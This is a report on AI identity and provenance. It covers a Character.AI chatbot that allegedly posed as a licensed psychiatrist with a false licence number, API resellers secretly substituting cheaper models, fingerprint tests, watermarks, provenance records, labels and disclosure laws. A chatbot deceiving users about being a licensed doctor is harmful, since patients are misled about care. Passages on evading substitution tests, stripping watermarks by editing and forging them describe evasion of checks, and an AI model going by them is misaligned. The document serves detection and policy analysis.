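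When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was role-playing lowered it to 12.4%. A business that wants a chatbot with a professional manner can therefore reduce the risk by adding a sentence like Diep's, though a third of the answers still didn't mention AI.

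Pennsylvania alleges that a chatbot in public use claimed to be a licensed doctor. In May 2026 the state's Shapiro Administration announced a lawsuit against Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. The suit concerns a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", according to Michigan Public's (2026) report on the complaint. When a state investigator described feeling sad and empty, Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. Asked whether it could judge if medication might help, the chatbot allegedly replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also allegedly said that it had studied at Imperial College London and held a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a false licence number. Emilie had taken part in more than 45,000 interactions by mid-April, according to the law firm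 Dechert.

Trademark law is little help here, because a made-up licence doesn't imitate any company's mark. Pennsylvania is relying on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence to present themselves as a licensed medical professional. Laws that require bots to identify themselves as bots may not help either. Gausen and colleagues mention that Character.AI shows a notice in its chats that the user is talking to an AI, but a person can believe that notice and still think that an AI with a licence number has passed some kind of medical check.

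The state sued Character.AI and wants a court order to stop the platform's characters from posing as licensed professionals. The company can point out that one of its users created the character Emilie. There seems to be no ruling yet.

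## Services that sell one model under another's name

A chatbot that calls itself Claude by accident fools few people, because the page around it usually shows the real maker's brand. Someone who buys access to a model through an API has less evidence of which model is answering. Their software sends a prompt with the name of a model, such as "gpt-5", and gets text back. The reply usually repeats the name, but the seller's software can put any name in that field. Researchers call it model substitution when a seller promises one model and serves another.

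### Why a seller would do it

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists official prices from December 2025 of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and $0.42 for DeepSeek's chat model. A reseller that charges $10 and passes on real GPT-5 answers makes no profit. If it sends every prompt to DeepSeek instead, it keeps $9.58. If it sends one prompt in five, it keeps about $1.92 and is much harder to catch.

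*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes less blatant substitutions, in which a seller uses a smaller model from the same family or a compressed version of the right model, with weights stored less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A seller may also reroute prompts to another model when the right one is busy. Asking the model its name doesn't help much, since in the paper's tests even truthful replies gave only the family name.

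OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't officially offer their models in mainland China, so developers there buy from middlemen. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found access to Claude at as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. The sellers allegedly kept prices low with stolen credentials and substituted models, and sold their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some claims about this trade rest on unverified interviews and circumstantial evidence. A very low price doesn't prove substitution, because a reseller that pays with a stolen card can sell the real Claude cheaply.

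### The CISPA audit

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at the German information security research centre CISPA, audited what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models using the reseller's own credentials, get around regional blocks and don't document where the answers come from. The definition excludes Microsoft's Azure and the marketplace OpenRouter, which disclose their routes.

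Academics probably use these services more than their readers realise. Of 92 papers accepted by two 2024 conferences whose public code called a commercial language model, the researchers found that 21 (23%) did so through a shadow API. Searching for the same web addresses elsewhere led them to 17 services and 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. If a service swapped the model, a paper's results may describe a different model from the one the paper names. Fifteen of the 17 services had no clearly identifiable operator, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

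The researchers then bought access to eight models from each of three popular services, which they labelled A, E and H, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its prompts). They tested each endpoint with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends prepared questions and finds the closest match among 60 known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Another three (12.50%) matched the right one, but their distance from its fingerprint was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

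| Model advertised | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An earlier DeepSeek-V3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of these matches look like fraud, such as a small free model sold as GPT-4o-mini at 9% above OpenAI's price. But four of the eleven endpoints matched a model that costs more than the one advertised, which doesn't fit a profit motive and suggests careless routing or a tool that confuses closely related models. The two endpoints sold as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should do far worse. LLMmap may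 have been right that these endpoints differed from GPT-5 but wrong about which model they served.

When the researchers tested LLMmap on their own endpoints, where they knew which model was running, it wrongly flagged 3% of genuine endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-positive rate, fewer than one of the eleven failures would be expected by chance. But resellers may alter prompts in ways the researchers' endpoints did not, so the true false-positive rate could be higher.

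The largest gap in performance appeared where the services seemed to be running the advertised model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. On a legal test the services scored 40 to 43 points lower than the API. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites the medical result as an example of routing to an inferior model, but LLMmap identified all three endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Because the drop was almost identical at three separately run services, they may also share a supplier or a default setting.

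Across the 24 endpoints, price relative to the official price did not predict the loss of accuracy, although 24 is a small sample for ruling out a link. The tests ran from September to December 2025 and covered only three services, so the 45.83% is not an estimate for the whole market.

### Ten API gateways

Developers also buy from gateways, which offer many companies' models through one account and one bill. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, ACM Internet Measurement Conference, 2026) reports tests of ten commercial gateways. The researchers sent each model 55 problems in mathematics, science, recent events and geography, repeating each problem five times. Software trained on answers from the official APIs then judged whether each of the model's 275 replies came from the advertised model, using features such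 as the number of reasoning steps and whether the final answer was right.

The software recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. The gateway that scored 35% did much better on GPT-4o (86%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (90%), so a high score on one model is weak evidence about a gateway's other models. The middling scores are consistent with a gateway swapping the model for only some prompts, though hidden instructions could also lower them.

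Two gateways also overcharged for GPT-4o, one by 7.6% and the other by 62.8%, while eight charged exactly what their published prices implied. The gateway that overcharged most scored 92% on GPT-5, so it was apparently serving mostly the right model. Lin and colleagues found no disclosure of any of these practices in the gateways' documentation. They anonymized the gateways, so buyers can't use the results to choose one.

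### Comparing two sets of answers

In most of these tests, the tester sends the same prompts many times to the official model and to the suspect endpoint, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source. A single pair of answers is not enough to tell, because a language model can word its answer differently each time.

The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

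MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the official model, y and y′ are two from the suspect model, and E means the average over many pairs. The kernel, k, scores how similar two answers are. If the two sources are the same, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from one source, and the result is zero.

Suppose the tester asks the model to schedule a meeting and offers it three equivalent calendar tools. The official model picks them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the suspect model with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The simplest kernel scores 1 if two answers pick the same tool and 0 if they don't. Two official answers match with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, two suspect answers with probability 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36, and an official and a suspect answer with probability 0.28 + 0.08 + 0.02 =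 0.38. So MMD² is 0.54 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.14. With this kernel, MMD² also equals the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities, 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01.

Whether 0.14 is large depends on how many answers the tester collected, which a permutation test takes into account. The tester pools all the answers, shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD². Repeating this a thousand times shows how large MMD² gets by chance. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the two sources differ. With ten answers from each source, the shuffles in this example average about 0.12, so 0.14 is not evidence of a difference. With fifty from each, the average falls to about 0.024, and fewer than one shuffle in a hundred reaches 0.14.

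A seller can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. If half the suspect's answers come from the real model, its shares become 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. Each difference from the real model's shares halves, so MMD² falls to a quarter of its value, 0.035, which is hard to distinguish from chance with fifty answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a method for this case that focuses on answers the advertised model would hardly ever give. Partial substitution adds a few of these, whereas honest changes to a model's settings tend to shift all of its answers a little.

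### Why honest sellers fail the tests

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on tool choices like those in the calendar example. The test uses 20 tasks with 50 answers each and costs less than a dollar per endpoint. The paper compares it with two tests that examine a model's wording: Model Equality Testing (MET), which uses MMD, and a rank-based test called RUT. All three tests detected the difference in all 630 pairs of different models.

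The tests differed in how often they wrongly flagged an honest seller. Many services add hidden system prompts, which change how the model writes. MET compares two answers position by position, so one extra word at the start shifts every later word out of alignment. To measure the effect of system prompts, Wang and colleagues added a blank, short or long one to each of five small models. They didn't change the weights, so any alarm in these 15 trials was false.

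| Test | What it compares | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MET | Wording | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| RUT | How typical the wording is of the real model | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| LLMmap, adapted | Meaning of the text | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| AgentProv | Choice of tool | 1 of 15 (7%) |

Adding a system prompt consisting of a single space made MET falsely flag three of the five models. Tool choices are steadier because a new instruction rarely changes which calendar tool a model chooses. But AgentProv was tested in only 15 trials, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 30%. It also raised false alarms in two of six cases when the added prompt set rules for calling tools.

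False alarms matter most when few sellers cheat. Suppose 10 of 100 endpoints substitute the model, and the other 90 are honest but add a system prompt. A test that catches every substitution but has a 67% false-alarm rate would flag about 70 endpoints, only 10 of them correctly. With a 7% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 16. Earlier work with MET flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and hidden prompts may account for some of those.

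Compression causes a different kind of alarm because it changes the model. Two models passed MET, RUT and AgentProv when their weights were stored in 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, both failed MET and RUT, and one failed AgentProv. Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the seller promised. In other experiments, Cai and colleagues trained software to tell 8-bit versions from the originals by their text, and it did no better than chance. A buyer who uses these tests could therefore easily miss mild compression.

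Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models bought through the reseller OpenRouter with the same models bought directly from OpenAI, and all nine matched. They caution that even a failed test doesn't prove substitution or misconduct. Such tests need a trustworthy copy of the real model for comparison, and a seller that recognises the test questions can pass by sending only those to the genuine model.

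### Who can sue

Selling Qwen's answers as GPT-4o-mini is a clear case of passing off, like a bartender substituting a cheaper cola for the brand ordered. The seller uses OpenAI's model name in its price list, which is a use in commerce, and the buyer is mistaken from the moment of purchase. As with a chatbot that misnames itself, *Dastar* doesn't help the seller. OpenAI could sue under section 32 or section 43(a)(1)(A). A reseller that really supplies GPT-5 can say so under nominative fair use, though it may be breaking OpenAI's ban on resale.

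If a seller charges for GPT-5 and serves GPT-5-mini, the buyer is misled about the product but not its maker, so false advertising under section 43(a)(1)(B) fits better than a claim based on confusion about source. A published price list is advertising, unlike a chatbot's private reply, and a model's name is a statement of fact that plainly affects what people will pay. The Ninth Circuit's requirement in *Vericool* of an "observable" characteristic shouldn't be much of an obstacle, because the two models differ measurably in accuracy. A claim about compression would be harder to argue, because a compressed Llama is arguably still Llama. The plaintiff would have to show that the seller promised full precision or that buyers take the name to mean it. A survey of developers could test how buyers understand the name.

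OpenAI could bring a federal false-advertising claim against a service that sells another model as OpenAI's, since customers may blame OpenAI for poor answers. An honest reseller that loses business to the service could also bring one. Cheated customers can't bring this claim and have to rely on contract law or a state consumer-protection statute.

A contract claim is simple in principle because the seller promised one model and delivered another. The usual measure of damages is the difference in value, which at the prices above is less than $10 per million tokens. A researcher who has to repeat experiments loses far more, which Zhang and colleagues estimate at $50 to $500 in fees and about 40 hours of work per paper. A court might award those losses if the seller could have foreseen them, but terms of service often exclude them.

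A fingerprint would probably be enough to start a lawsuit. The seller's routing records and supplier bills would be much better evidence, and the buyer could demand them in discovery.

The main difficulty may be finding someone to sue, because most of the 17 services had no clearly identifiable operator. Many also sell primarily to customers outside the United States, and the Supreme Court held in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) that the Lanham Act covers only infringing uses of a mark in American commerce. No American court appears to have decided a case about model substitution.

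### Products built on another company's model

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own work. Within hours a developer intercepted the tool's traffic and found a model ID containing "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat. The ID referred to Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models. Cursor quickly confirmed the connection, and one of its founders said leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake.

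Cursor changed Kimi K2.5 substantially before selling it as Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor trained the model further on a large collection of code, then by trial and error on programming tasks. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* later named Kimi K2.5 on Cursor's site, and Cursor also credits it as the base of the next version, Composer 2.5.

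Cursor's use of Moonshot's model resembles reverse passing off, but Moonshot would probably lose such a claim. Cursor built its own product on the model, so under *Dastar* it would probably count as the origin of that product. A company that merely forwarded its customers' prompts to Moonshot's API would be closer to reselling Moonshot's product under its own name. Not disclosing a base model usually isn't false advertising either, though some customers would care which model was used, especially businesses with rules about Chinese suppliers.

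Fingerprints might expose an undisclosed base model, depending on how much it has been retrained. Wang and colleagues tested three models that one developer had made by retraining three different bases, and each was closer to its own base than to the other two retrained models. But a Qwen model trained to reason at length was about 14 times as far from related models as they were from each other. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot staff found Composer's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to be identical to Kimi's. That is a strong hint, but a developer can copy a tokenizer without using the model.

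A licence can require credit that trademark law doesn't. Kimi K2.5 is released under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. According to BestHub, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". The name has to appear on the user interface, and cozypet points out in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* that Cursor's showed only "Composer 2". BestHub infers from Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation that it had passed the threshold. A company worth that much very probably earns enough, though its valuation doesn't measure its revenue.

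Whether Cursor broke the licence is still unclear. Moonshot staff publicly questioned its compliance, but the company then said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Such an agreement can replace the terms of the public licence.

The standard MIT and Apache 2.0 licences require certain notices to accompany copies of a model's weights. A company that keeps the model on its own servers and sells only the answers distributes no copies, so these licences do not require it to disclose which model it uses. Meta's Llama licences go further and require products that contain Llama to display "Built with Llama", and the names of models developed from it to begin with "Llama".

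Normally only the licensor, not a customer who feels misled, can enforce these clauses. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that ignoring an open-source licence's attribution terms can be copyright infringement, which makes it easier to get a court order to stop it. That case was about software written by people, whereas a model's weights are numbers set by an automated process, and American courts don't appear to have settled whether copyright protects them. If it doesn't, Moonshot would have to rely on contract law, and might have no claim against a company that got the weights from someone else and never agreed to the licence.

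## How watermarks, provenance records and labels work

An answer from an API usually comes with no reliable sign of its source, so fingerprinting has to infer the model from patterns in its output. A company can add a marker when it generates content with AI. It can hide a watermark in the words or pixels, which is a statistical signal that software can detect. It can attach a provenance record, which is digitally signed data about who made or edited a file and how. Or it can show a visible label such as "AI-generated". People need software to read the first two, so a hidden watermark doesn't help a viewer who only looks at the picture, whereas anyone can see Getty's logo.

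### The green-list watermark of 2023

A language model writes one token at a time. At most steps several tokens would fit, and the model picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used this freedom to hide a signal. Before each new token, their software does three things:

1. It feeds the previous token into a secret formula, which produces a random-looking number.
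2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a "red" list.
3. It raises the model's scores for the green tokens by a fixed amount, and the model then chooses as usual.

Readers don't notice, because both lists are full of ordinary words and the lists change with every token. Anyone who has the formula can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens, without any access to the model. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens about γ of the time. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

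z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, and g is the number of green ones. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count, or how much that count typically varies by chance.

In a 200-token passage with γ = 0.25, an ordinary writer would use about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, the surplus is 30 and z is about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of 4, which ordinary text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

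Under the usual bell-curve approximation, a z of 4.9 would arise by chance about once in two million passages. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that using this approximation leads to more false alarms than it predicts. If each token independently has a 25% chance of being green, the exact figure is about one in 450,000, which is more than four times as often but still very rare.

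Watermarks are much harder to detect in short passages. If 40% of the tokens are green in a passage of only 50 tokens, z is 2.4, which is too low for the detector to flag. Predictable text is also harder to detect, because after "Barack" the model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list it is on. In tests on 200-token passages with half the vocabulary green, 98.4% passed the threshold, and the failures were mostly passages where the model had little choice, such as memorised text.

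### The text watermarks of 2026

The green-list method changes the probability of each word, which slightly changes the writing. SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini products since 2024, can keep those probabilities the same and change only the source of randomness used to choose words.

Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely to come next. SynthID-Text draws two candidates from the model's own probabilities. It uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give each word a score of 0 or 1, then chooses the candidate with the higher score. If "big" scores 1 and "large" scores 0, "big" is chosen three times in four, because "large" is chosen only when both draws are "large". The scores are reversed just as often after other words, so the two words are equally common over many sentences. But a detector with the key can check the scores, and the chosen word will have scored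 1 in 62.5% of such cases, compared with 50% in unwatermarked text. SynthID-Text repeats this process over several rounds to strengthen the signal.

Google tested the method on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant drop in users' ratings, according to *Watermarking* (2026). In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the open-source version on two other models. On prose, watermarking made no more difference than changing the random seed. On code, one model lost about three percentage points of correctness and the other had no measurable loss. The detector did little better than guessing on code, because code gives a model so few choices about what to write next.

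Text watermarks have spread quickly because of a European duty to mark AI-generated content, which began in August 2026. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, and by early December it was marking text worldwide from every model listed in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, going back to Claude Opus 3. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI announced its own design, textGrain, in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union, and as an option for API customers anywhere. The French company Mistral published another design on December 2.

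Few people can check for these marks, because Anthropic and OpenAI give their text detectors only to approved users, such as researchers and, in Anthropic's case, regulators and fact-checkers. A reader who doubts a forwarded newspaper article therefore can't test it. Each detector also looks for only one company's key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a match means Claude was probably involved at some point, perhaps to translate or heavily edit a person's work. Another company's model may still have written text that doesn't match.

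Watermarks could help buyers catch some of the model substitution that fingerprinting is now used to detect. A long passage from a service that sells Claude should contain Claude's mark, so its absence would be suspicious. But Anthropic warns that several older models may not mark text reliably if the developer changes certain sampling settings, which a reseller could do without meaning to deceive anyone.

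Outsiders without the key struggle even to confirm that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and never detected the watermark that Anthropic says is there. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable that two Claude models without watermarks lacked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were unevenly spread, so the result was inconclusive under the plan Desyatirikov had fixed in advance. When Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, one of them developed a similar pattern, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation.

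### How often text detectors are right

Developers ran the tests below on their own designs, with different models and texts, so the rows don't rank the designs.

| Watermark and text | False-alarm target | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, 200 tokens | 0.003% | 98.4% |
| textGrain, 200 tokens on psychology | 1% | About 80% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens on psychology | 1% | About 95% |
| textGrain, after a quarter of the words change | 1% | 17% |
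| Mistral's Keyrings, 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91–95% |

The Mistral row comes from Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which ranks Mistral's own design above textGrain and SynthID-Text. OpenAI said textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. No independent group seems to have compared the deployed systems. Nemecek and colleagues noted in September that no company had published how it calibrates its detector.

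Ordinary editing weakens every text watermark, because each changed word dilutes the signal. In the green-list example, if editing leaves the mark in half the positions, the expected number of green tokens falls from 80 to 65 and z falls from 4.9 to 2.4. With the same proportion of edits, z would be 4.9 again if the text were four times as long.

Tests of how well text watermarks survive editing measure different things. *ByteMark* (2026) reports tests in which software deleted 15% of the words or inserted 15% more tokens at random. For the green-list method and SynthID-Text, a watermarked passage still scored higher than a human one in more than 95% of random pairings. The signal had survived, but a detector needs a fixed threshold, and one set on clean text may miss many edited passages that still score higher than human ones. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) reports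 that 88% to 98% of documents were still detected in simulations of two designs, where heavier editing left only about a third of the marked positions intact.

OpenAI's 17% is much worse, which may be due in part to the design of its watermark, textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses a text of n tokens in which editing leaves the mark in a fraction n⁻ᵖ of positions and the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks as n^(−q). For very long texts, textGrain can be detected only if p + q is below 1/2. For Gumbel-max, the method behind Mistral's watermark, 2p + q must be below 1. The two conditions are the same when q is zero, but as the text becomes more predictable, textGrain needs the mark to survive in more positions than Gumbel-max does. With q = 1/4 and 10,000 tokens, textGrain needs it to survive in roughly 10% of positions and Gumbel-max in roughly 3%.

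As in the tests for model substitution, false alarms matter more when true matches are rare, and editing makes them rarer. If 100 of 1,000 passages, each 200 tokens long, came unedited from a watermarked ChatGPT, then at OpenAI's rates the detector would flag 80 of those and about nine of the other 900, so nine in ten flags would be right. If users had changed a quarter of the words and detection fell to 17%, the detector would flag 17 passages correctly and still flag nine wrongly, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) recommends that a detector report its score, threshold and expected error rate, and that people treat the result as one piece of evidence. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark.

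### Images, audio and video

Images have far more room for a hidden signal than sentences do. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's software adds the watermark after a model has produced the image, so it works with any image model. One program writes the watermark and a matching program reads it. The watermark can also carry a short message, which lets Google distinguish between models or services, and the reading program can return no answer when the evidence is unclear.

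OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Other adopters include NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao. gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) reports that the watermark survives common changes such as compression, cropping and colour adjustment.

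| Content | Main marks in use | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Text | SynthID-Text (Google), a version of it (Anthropic), textGrain (OpenAI) | Mostly approved organisations |
| Images | SynthID (Google, OpenAI and others), provenance records (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Anyone |
| Audio | SynthID (Google, OpenAI) | Anyone |
| Video | SynthID (Google and others) | Anyone |

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on October 7, 2026, for images, audio and video. Google DeepMind's page *Google SynthID*, where anyone can upload a file, lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao among the partners whose output the detector covers, with Apple to follow. A shared detector is much better than separate tools for each company, but it can't identify output from a developer that adds no mark. OpenAI's own checking tool gives no verdict when it finds nothing.

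Hidden marks may be replacing visible ones. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that Google began letting users do this in August 2026, while keeping the hidden SynthID watermark. People who come across a picture without the visible mark have to upload it somewhere to check for a watermark.

### Why a forged mark misleads

People can remove marks from content that has them and forge them on content that never did.

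A forged watermark passes detection because the detector tests for a pattern and has no record of who added it. Finding Google's watermark in an image is evidence that Google's model made the image only as long as nobody else can produce that watermark. Many image watermarks don't depend on what the picture shows, so they look equally valid on any picture. *MetaSeal* (2025) proposes tying the watermark to a particular picture with a cryptographic signature, so that a watermark moved to another picture would fail the check.

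A forged watermark can harm the AI company whose mark it imitates. Suppose someone adds Google's SynthID watermark to a faked picture of a politician taking a bribe. A journalist uploads it, and the detector reports that Google's AI made it. *Reject and Report* (2026) argues that, since the model's owner bears this harm, the owner needs to know about attempted forgeries as well as reject them. A forged mark on a genuine photograph can also lead people who trust the detector to conclude that a real event never happened.

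In the Getty case, a model put Getty's visible logo on pictures it generated. In watermark forgery, a person adds an AI company's invisible signal to a picture the company's model did not make. This is passing off in the everyday sense, but a trademark claim would be awkward because nobody sees the signal. Any confusion starts when someone runs the detector and reads the company's name in the result.

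### Provenance records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. Its records go by the name Content Credentials. Adobe's software, some cameras and several image generators create them, in roughly these steps:

1. The program writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as the tool that made it, the date and any edits.
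2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file's data changes, and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the signer should have.
4. It includes a certificate, in which an issuing authority confirms whose key it is. Secure websites use the same kind of certificate.
5. Later, a viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature and the certificate.

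A valid record shows that the named signer made the statements in it and that the protected data hasn't changed since, but not that the statements are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard was never designed to determine authenticity, and that its integrity check leaves out some parts of the file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that a signer can attach a record to a picture long after it was taken, so the record's reliability depends on the signer.

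Signatures appeal to companies worried about impersonation. Any person or AI model can put Getty's name on a picture, but only a holder of Getty's key can sign as Getty. The protection is weaker if people don't look closely at the name. A certificate could correctly identify a company called "Open AI", and readers could still confuse it with OpenAI.

The bigger weakness of provenance records is that they are easily lost. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing, taking a screenshot or changing the file format can remove them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most upload paths strip the data. A picture that has lost its record looks the same as one that never had one.

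Few people have measured how platforms handle provenance records. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. There seems to be no comparable test from 2026.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that treating every file without a record as suspect wouldn't work yet, because all genuine pictures would need records and every platform would have to preserve them. Until then, the rule would cast doubt on nearly every family photograph. Companies therefore increasingly use a watermark and a record together. The watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, but the record holds more detail when it survives. The two can appear to conflict. For example, if a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real picture, the record may name a camera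 while the watermark indicates AI.

### What people conclude from labels

Labelling content as AI-generated reliably lowers people's opinion of it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a nationally representative sample of British adults rated labelled texts as less accurate. Whether the text was one-sided or balanced made no significant difference. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews other evidence, including 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among those who already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when the label said AI had made them.

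People can doubt a text and still be persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. Sharing also seems hard to change. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) compares labels that say how a post was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. A plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them, while warnings of harm did more to reduce sharing.

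A label's wording changes what people think it means. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises research in which people correctly understood "AI Generated" as describing how the content was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that the maker had intended to deceive. A platform that labels an honest illustration "Manipulated" therefore implies that its maker meant to deceive people. In a comparison of ten label designs, all ten convinced people that AI had made or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

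Labels also affect content that doesn't have them. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with those images, as intended. But it also made them more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled AI images. Credibility warnings on news have a similar side effect, called the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), unlabelled items gain credibility even after researchers explain the labelling policy.

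Some of this gain is rational, but how much depends on the share of AI-generated pictures that a platform labels. Suppose 40 of 100 pictures are AI-generated and the platform labels 30% of them, or 12. Of the 88 pictures without a label, 28 are AI-generated, so a viewer who assumes that every unlabelled picture is a photograph will be wrong about 32% of the time. If the platform labelled 90% of the AI-generated pictures, the figure would be about 6%.

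None of these experiments measured whose product people thought they were looking at, which is what matters in trademark law. An "AI-generated" label on a picture with Getty's logo would correct the belief that it is a photograph. But Getty has its own AI image generator, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that Getty's software had made the picture. A label that also named the model would be much more useful.

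## What labelling and disclosure laws require

Few labelling laws require companies to name the model or its maker. Most require only some sign that AI was involved, which may be visible to people or readable only by software. The table lists the main rules, all of which are scheduled to be in force by December 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: tell people they face an AI | Providers | August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
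| EU: hidden marks in content | Providers | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for older systems | Same |
| EU: visible labels on deepfakes and some text | Professional users | August 2, 2026 | Same |
| China: visible and hidden labels | AI services and platforms | September 1, 2025 | Set by existing laws |
| California: hidden data in media | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | August 2, 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
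| California: companion chatbots | Operators | January 1, 2026 | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| California: implied medical licences | Developers and deployers | January 1, 2026 | Action by licensing boards |
| Utah: admit to being AI | Businesses dealing with consumers | May 1, 2024 | Fine of $2,500 per violation |
| South Korea: notices and labels | AI businesses | January 22, 2026 | 30 million won, with fines on hold at first |
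| India: labels on synthetic media | Online platforms | February 20, 2026 | Loss of legal immunity |
| US: no impersonating governments or businesses | Anyone in commerce | April 1, 2024 | Over $50,000 per violation |

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

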